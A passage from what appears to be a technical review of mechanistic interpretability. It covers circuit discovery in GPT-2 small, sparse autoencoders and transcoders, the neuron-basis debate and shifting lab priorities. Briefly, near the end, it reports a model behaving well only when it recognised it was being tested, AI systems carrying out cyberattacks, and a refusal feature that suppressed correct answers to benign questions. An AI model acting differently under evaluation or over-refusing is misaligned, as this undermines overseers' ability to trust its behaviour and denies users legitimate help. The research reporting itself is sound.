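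A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism. The problem is probably harder to notice because these circuits are so large. Khadka's search needed only 211 edges for IOI, so a limit of 1,600 edges leaves room for a second task. The merger doesn't always happen, however. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, one mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on the other task.

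### Circuits found on one sentence form and scored on another

Nobody would mix two tasks by accident, but the prompts for one task could differ in the same way. Rai and colleagues wrote seven versions of IOI, found a circuit for each with EAP-IG, and scored every circuit on every version. In the "letters" version, "Person X" and "Person Y" take the place of the names. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small:

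| Circuit found on | Right name first | Subject first | Both orders | Letters | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Subject first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The fair comparison is within a column, between a circuit found on other prompts and the one found on that column's prompts. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scores lower by more than the score would vary by chance, which they estimate by resampling the test prompts.

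By this rule, none of the seven pairs of IOI versions compared in GPT-2 small transfers in both directions. Six transfer in one direction. For example, the subject-first circuit scores 0.55 on prompts with the right name first, close to the 0.59 that those prompts' own circuit scores. In the other direction, the right-name-first circuit scores only 0.52 on subject-first prompts, where the subject-first circuit scores 0.85. The seventh pair, the version with names in both orders and the version with letters, transfers in neither direction.

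In sequence completion, by contrast, circuits transfer in both directions for all three pairs. The EAP-IG circuit found on the simplest sequences scored 0.88 and 0.89 on two harder kinds, slightly above the 0.82 scored by the circuits found on those harder kinds. A change of wording therefore doesn't always require a new circuit.

Transfer results depend a good deal on the discovery method. Exact patching reproduced the main IOI failures. The names circuit scored 0.62 on letters against 0.90, and the letters circuit scored 0.65 on names against 0.94. With plain EAP, six of the seven IOI circuits scored below 0.3 on their own prompts. A circuit's score on other prompts can't show whether it transfers if it fails to reproduce the model's behaviour on the prompts used to find it.

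The names circuit fails on the letters prompts and the letters circuit fails on the names prompts, which Rai and colleagues regard as their strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. The two circuits share about 46% of their edges, compared with about 73% for circuits from two halves of the same prompt set and 5% for two random sets of edges of this size.

But some of the gap between names and letters may instead come from a poor circuit for the mixed orders. The subject-first circuit scores 0.77 on letters, much nearer to the letters circuit's 0.83, and it beats the both-orders circuit on prompts in both orders. A poor mixed-order circuit can't explain the gap in the other direction, where the letters circuit scores about 0.6 on names in either column that includes the subject-first order.

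Scores on prompts with three people also need careful interpretation, because GPT-2 small gets only 61% of those prompts right. A circuit may score badly on them partly because the model has little ability for the circuit to reproduce.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions across three models and four tasks. Transfer worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. A one-way transfer is hard to interpret because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might only overlap.

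### Grouping the prompts before the search

Their remedy is to sort the prompts first and look for a circuit in each group:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
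4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

Rai and colleagues ran the algorithm on a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, without labelling the prompts by task. It formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence groups scored well on sequence prompts and near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. When the prompts were split at random instead, every group's circuit worked on both tasks.

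Within IOI, the method separated names from letters perfectly and the two name orders roughly, with passive sentences scattered among the groups. The split by name order agrees with the findings of Franco and colleagues. They also found that Pythia is more sensitive to the template's wording than to name order, so the variations worth testing depend on the model.

Even within a single task, Rai and colleagues had to specify the number of groups, because their automatic rule typically chose about ten when there were only two or three kinds of prompt. For pairs of versions whose circuits transfer in at least one direction, the groups' circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Prompts with similar wording could also have similar edge scores for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. Rai and colleagues reasonably treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

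### How much circuits vary on the same task

Two circuits from different templates may differ only because the search is unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) starts from the finding that EAP-IG's circuits change significantly when researchers draw a fresh sample of prompts from the same source. It proposes a replacement, CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful in tests on GPT-2 small and three other models. The paper still recommends a separate search for each template, because different templates activated distinct circuits.

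*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds part of the cause in the model itself. In GPT-2 small, an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt on IOI and greater-than, even with exact patching, so an average over a limited number of prompts depends on which prompts are sampled. A cut-off exaggerates this variation, because an edge that drops from just inside the top 5% to just outside it leaves the circuit even though its score has barely changed. The paper's measure counts all edges equally, so the strongest edges may form a stable core that it doesn't detect.

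Li and Subramani studied whether a model relies on the same components from one prompt to the next. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, but not GPT-2. The six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions and hard science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, researchers used EAP-IG and relevance patching to rank the model's heads and MLPs, and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. It contained a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with relevance patching. When a component had to appear for every prompt, the average for EAP-IG fell to 38.5%.

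The 88.6% agreement between prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLPs, and a prompt's circuit has about 23 components. More than 93% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits for the Gemma models were MLPs. A circuit like that includes most of the model's MLPs, so the circuits for any two prompts would overlap heavily.

### Whether the components matter more for their own task

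The same fact creates a problem for specificity, which Li and Subramani measure separately:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other five tasks' circuits

The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 points for relevance patching, so the components in these circuits matter, but only slightly more to their own task than to the others.

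Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components that look general-purpose. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever words the task required.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. Their specificity gaps were 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for relevance patching, but the task's circuit covered only about 4% of a single prompt's circuit. IOI was an exception to the specificity result, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That would make sense if attention heads perform most of the computation for IOI, as they do in GPT-2 small.

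The 0.7 points can't be applied directly to GPT-2 small. The handmade IOI circuit contains no MLPs, and Rai and colleagues' IOI and sequence circuits fail on each other's tasks, which suggests that they are fairly specific. But Rai and colleagues ran each circuit alone, whereas Li and Subramani removed circuits from the model. If every task needs a certain component, running circuits alone might not reveal it, while removing circuits that contain it could produce a large effect mostly because of that component. Showing that a circuit is specific therefore requires both tests.

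### The worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on a few prompts within its own template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* gives these results for a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task, in which the two prompts match except in the names or the years:

| KL divergence | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 95th percentile | 1.65 | 0.20 |
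| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit holds up well. Even in its ten worst cases, the years it rates most likely are all valid answers. This includes cases where the model assigns the highest probability to a round number such as 30 and the circuit assigns it to 21.

On some prompts, the IOI circuit strongly favours the wrong name. In one of the ten worst cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit gives "Jacob" a logit more than 6 above that of any other word. The corrupted prompt also contained the name "Jacob", which might have contributed to the error. The corrupted prompt contained the subject's name in two more of the ten cases, but not in the other seven.

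Eight of those ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight objects in the data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Grouping all the prompts by object gave this more support, though the circuit also did badly with some other objects, and they don't propose a mechanism. They used only prompts with the right name first, so the circuit may also do badly on other kinds of prompts.

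How the prompts are paired strongly affects these numbers. When the corrupted prompt could have any place and object, the mean divergence for IOI rose from 0.59 to 5.15. In many of the worst cases the circuit predicted "them", a sensible ending for the corrupted prompt, where a third person gives something to the first two. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test because the explanation of the circuit never mentions places or objects. The test is a fair challenge to that explanation, but the matched pairs better show how the circuit performs under the conditions in which researchers found it.

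### Checks for a new circuit

A good first step is to hold whole templates back from the search. If a random split puts the same wording in both halves, a circuit can depend on that wording and still score well on the test half. On each new template, it helps to record the scores of the circuit under test, the full model, and a circuit found on that template. A low score for the circuit under test means little if the model can't do the task or the search can't find a good circuit there. Repeating the search on two halves of the original prompts shows roughly how much variation to expect.

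Tests of the IOI circuit on other word orders should include both orders of the names, scored separately, and at least one sentence that mentions the right name again. The labels for positions in the circuit's definition must not reveal the answer. "Any name that has appeared before" is a safer label than "the second mention of the subject", because an experimenter can apply it without knowing which name is wrong.

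An unrelated task makes a good control if the model can do it. In GPT-2 small, greater-than and sequence completion qualify, but arithmetic doesn't, because the model got none of Rai and colleagues' sums right. The experimenter should run the IOI circuit alone on the control task, then remove the circuit from the full model and measure how much performance on the control task drops.

It is useful to report the worst cases as well as the average, and a few hundred prompts are enough for a useful estimate. If 5% of prompts have a divergence above some value, the chance that 59 random prompts all fall below it is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The largest divergence among 59 prompts is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The same bound for the 99th percentile requires 299 prompts. Reading the ten worst prompts can also help, since a shared object or word order may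 point to a missing part of the circuit. Even 299 prompts will probably miss much rarer failures, with only a 3% chance of including one that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

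## Features, neurons and larger models

A circuit of heads and MLPs can reproduce the model's behaviour on new prompts without showing what its parts compute. The greater-than circuit, for example, includes MLP 10, which runs on every token, whether or not there are years to compare. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) argues that heads and neurons are the wrong units because one of them can do several unrelated jobs, and a circuit diagram doesn't show which job matters.

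Circuits can also consist of features, which are directions in the model's activations. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Polish surnames.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Features have to be learned, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that researchers train on recordings of a model's activations. Given an activation x, it computes

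z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. A feature's row in W_enc (its encoder vector) determines when it is active, and its column in W_dec (its decoder vector) is what it adds to the output x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term keeps x̂ close to x, and the second pushes most features to zero, so that only a few account for each activation. Kissane and colleagues used SAEs on attention outputs to study the position signal in IOI.

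A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE replaces an activation with an approximate copy.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this matters for circuits. Suppose patching shows that a Polish-surname feature before an MLP activates some feature after it. The link runs through thousands of neurons, so its strength depends on the prompt, and one experiment can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later active feature j at the same position is

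contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the earlier feature's decoder vector and e_j the later one's encoder vector. Only z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so researchers can look up the link without running any text.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to work out what some GPT-2 small features respond to without reading the text that activates them. For one feature in layer 8, the links led back to a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an earlier opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations, and the examples that most strongly activated it confirmed this.

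A large dot product can also be meaningless, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, which makes the vectors of unrelated features overlap. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note that many links between features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. So a link found in the weights still needs to be checked on real text.

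### The greater-than task with features

Dunefsky and colleagues revisited Hanna and colleagues' greater-than task, using a transcoder in place of MLP 10. They ran the 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the features whose activity varied most. The top three each responded to start years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years that followed. As in the original circuit, head 9.1 carried the start year to these features.

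They then kept only the k most variable features, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. They did the same with MLP 10's neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

This account is simpler than the one based on neurons, in which the ten most important neurons gave only a rough version of the pattern. It also fits Hanna and colleagues' suggestion that the MLPs might work as a lookup table, with each feature covering a range of years.

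The comparison ranked features and neurons by how much they vary, but those that vary a lot are not always the ones that help, so it may have understated what a well-chosen set of neurons can do. For example, adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it raised the logits of all the years about equally. The transcoder also performed worse than the original MLP, even with all its features. And because the method treats attention patterns as fixed, it can't explain why head 9.1 attends to the start year.

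### What the approximation leaves out

Marks and colleagues kept track of the missing part explicitly. They worked on Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2 small, and trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variance. Both the features and the error terms became nodes in the graph, and integrated gradients supplied the scores.

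Marks and colleagues mainly studied verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have" rather than "has". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron, so they also measured the circuits' performance without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for MLPs and attention did less harm.

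The circuits that people can read in full are smaller still. One with 86 nodes has two routes for matching the verb to the subject after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote verbs that match. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number across it. The algorithm is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

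Features were more useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions, using text in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

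How bad the errors are depends on the measure. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda broadly agreed in a reply but cautioned that such conversions are hard to get right. A feature circuit needs SAEs in several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

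A readable label can mislead even when the feature is real. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features in GPT-2 small that were more active when the model failed at IOI. The feature most strongly associated with failure, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the others. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is evidence against the idea that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering with the task. In four of five runs with different random prompts, a different feature ranked first.

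Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word except the right name as a failure, so their failure rates aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail even if it ranked the right name above the wrong one.

### Replacing every part of GPT-2

A feature circuit that takes attention patterns as given would miss much of the IOI mechanism, since the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) set out to address this by replacing every attention and MLP component in GPT-2 with transcoders. The design uses one kind for the MLPs, one for the values that heads copy, and one for the queries and keys.

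The last kind is new to this story. Two transcoders read the residual stream, and each describes a token with roughly 10 to 20 active features. One set of features rebuilds every head's query and the other every head's key. The score that decides how much position t attends to position s is then

score = q̂_t · k̂_s / 8

where q̂ and k̂ are the rebuilt query and key. The 8 is the square root of the 64 numbers in each. Since both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, plus some constant terms. For head 9.9, one could in principle see which query feature matches which feature at "Mary".

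However, no original components remain to limit the errors. If the rebuilt attention in layer 3 is slightly off, every later transcoder receives an input unlike those GPT-2 would have produced. A good fit for each layer alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole rebuilt model matches GPT-2.

### The case for neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that much of this machinery is unnecessary because a model's own neurons are interpretable enough. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that its best-known evidence against neurons was misread. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reported retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture. At least 99% of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original's.

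Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

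Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

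*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the text concerns either who wrote the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

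That partly answers the objection. A neuron in GPT-2 also writes a fixed vector, so Hanna and colleagues could analyse MLP 10 one neuron at a time. But an account of a circuit also has to explain why the neuron fires, and the description "adds John" doesn't identify which earlier components detected the Gospel. Tigges and colleagues traced these inputs and found that most neurons have one dominant computational role.

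The most direct challenge to the sparsity result is a study of 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons it had to keep on each token. These are the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Share of neurons kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
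| Gemma 3 27B | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The share falls as models get larger, but the number of neurons a researcher would have to examine rises twentyfold. The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

These counts cover everything a model needs to predict a token, so they don't rule out small circuits for single behaviours. On the agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used, about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the answer. Their count was much larger, but they defined "neuron" more broadly, to include any coordinate of an activation vector, not just the outputs of an MLP's nonlinearity. A sparse circuit also isn't necessarily easy to understand. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

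testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the laboratories can check whether the techniques work on closed models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. The results may also not transfer to GPT-2, which is an older and much smaller design than Qwen or Llama. In the one direct comparison, on the greater-than task, transcoder features gave a shorter description than neurons did. For a new GPT-2 circuit, it seems sensible to try the neurons first, since they add no reconstruction error, and to train transcoders if the list of neurons is too long to read.

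### Circuits in larger models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious attempt to find a circuit in a large model, with heads and MLPs as the circuit's components. It studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter on multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter version couldn't do this. When it had to give a letter, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the large model scored 68%.

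Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues measured each one's direct effect on the logits of A, B, C and D, and identified 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together supplied 80% of the positive effect. Patching these 45 components from a prompt with a different answer recovered almost all of the model's performance on that answer.

The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it, much as the name movers copy "Mary". Another head, in layer 24, carries information from the answer's text to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and found that they partly encode "the nth item in a list". When random letters replaced A to D, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads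 did. The search methods had scaled well, but what the heads represent was still only partly understood. The study mainly covered the end of the circuit and left out how Chinchilla determines the correct answer.

Each of Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, describes one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the predicted word. Transcoders replace the MLPs, error nodes account for the difference between the transcoders' outputs and the MLPs', and the attention patterns come from the original run. In the graph for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the path to "Austin" passes through features for Texas. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, Anthropic also argues in its report that models plan ahead when writing poetry and use concepts shared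 between languages.

Later work at Anthropic examined attention patterns. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. The model got all of them right, but when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced this to harm-detecting features in the keys and a refusal feature in the queries, which together stopped certain heads from attending to the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic describes such updates as preliminary, but intervening on the original model gives better evidence than a graph alone.

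### When a replacement reproduces the original

A replacement model with error nodes matches the original exactly on the prompt under study, however poor its features are, because the error term ε makes up the difference between the features' reconstruction x̂ and the original activation x. The match is therefore not evidence that the features explain anything.

A more demanding test removes the error terms and replaces every layer at once. The resulting model should still do the task, with a faithfulness score close to the original's, and predict ordinary text about as well as the original does. Bushnaq recommends caution in reporting the loss on ordinary text, because a linear scale hides that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The better a model gets, the harder it is to reduce its loss further.

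The replacement should also respond to changes as the original does. If turning down a feature changes the replacement's answer, it should change the original's too, as it did for Goel and colleagues' refusal feature. The "cryptographic keys" feature fails this test as an explanation of GPT-2's errors. For IOI, the replacement should also share the model's weaknesses, such as its weaker preference for "Mary" when the prompt repeats her name. A replacement that kept its full preference would be doing the task differently. If the claim is about the whole mechanism, the replacement also has to compute its own attention patterns.

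No replacement for GPT-2 discussed here has passed all of these tests. One that passed only some could still help researchers choose which features to study in the original.

### How the laboratories rank this work

Two of the groups that did most to develop circuit analysis have since made it a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability". Several people who wrote the post had worked on GPT-2 circuits, including Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall.

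The team argues that near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in some of them, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting one direction from its activations revealed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time, and SAEs did no better than this simpler method. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that it had learned too little by measuring reconstruction error. It now asks each project to show progress on a concrete task.

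In the post, Nanda and colleagues say that GPT-2 small is not a "robustly useful setting", because it's too easy to end up studying quirks that don't carry over to frontier models. They accept that projects on GPT-2 small can be good but hold them to a higher standard.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing models, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now, including cyberattacks on real systems. The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise.

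The argument for continuing is that it is hard to know in advance which research will pay off. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around uses within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected work might produce the largest breakthroughs, and want some of the field to pursue it, but think too many researchers already prefer it. A 2026 critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, adds that if studying a model's internals must always beat simpler methods on a metric, the only work that continues will be work that improves the metric, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

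Both sides have a point, but their goals partly differ. People who need to catch a misbehaving model this year have little reason to start with GPT-2 small, but finding out whether a network can be read like a computer program requires a model small enough to check the reading part by part. Turner and colleagues, who in August 2026 still called reading a network this way an ambitious hope, chose a one-layer transformer.
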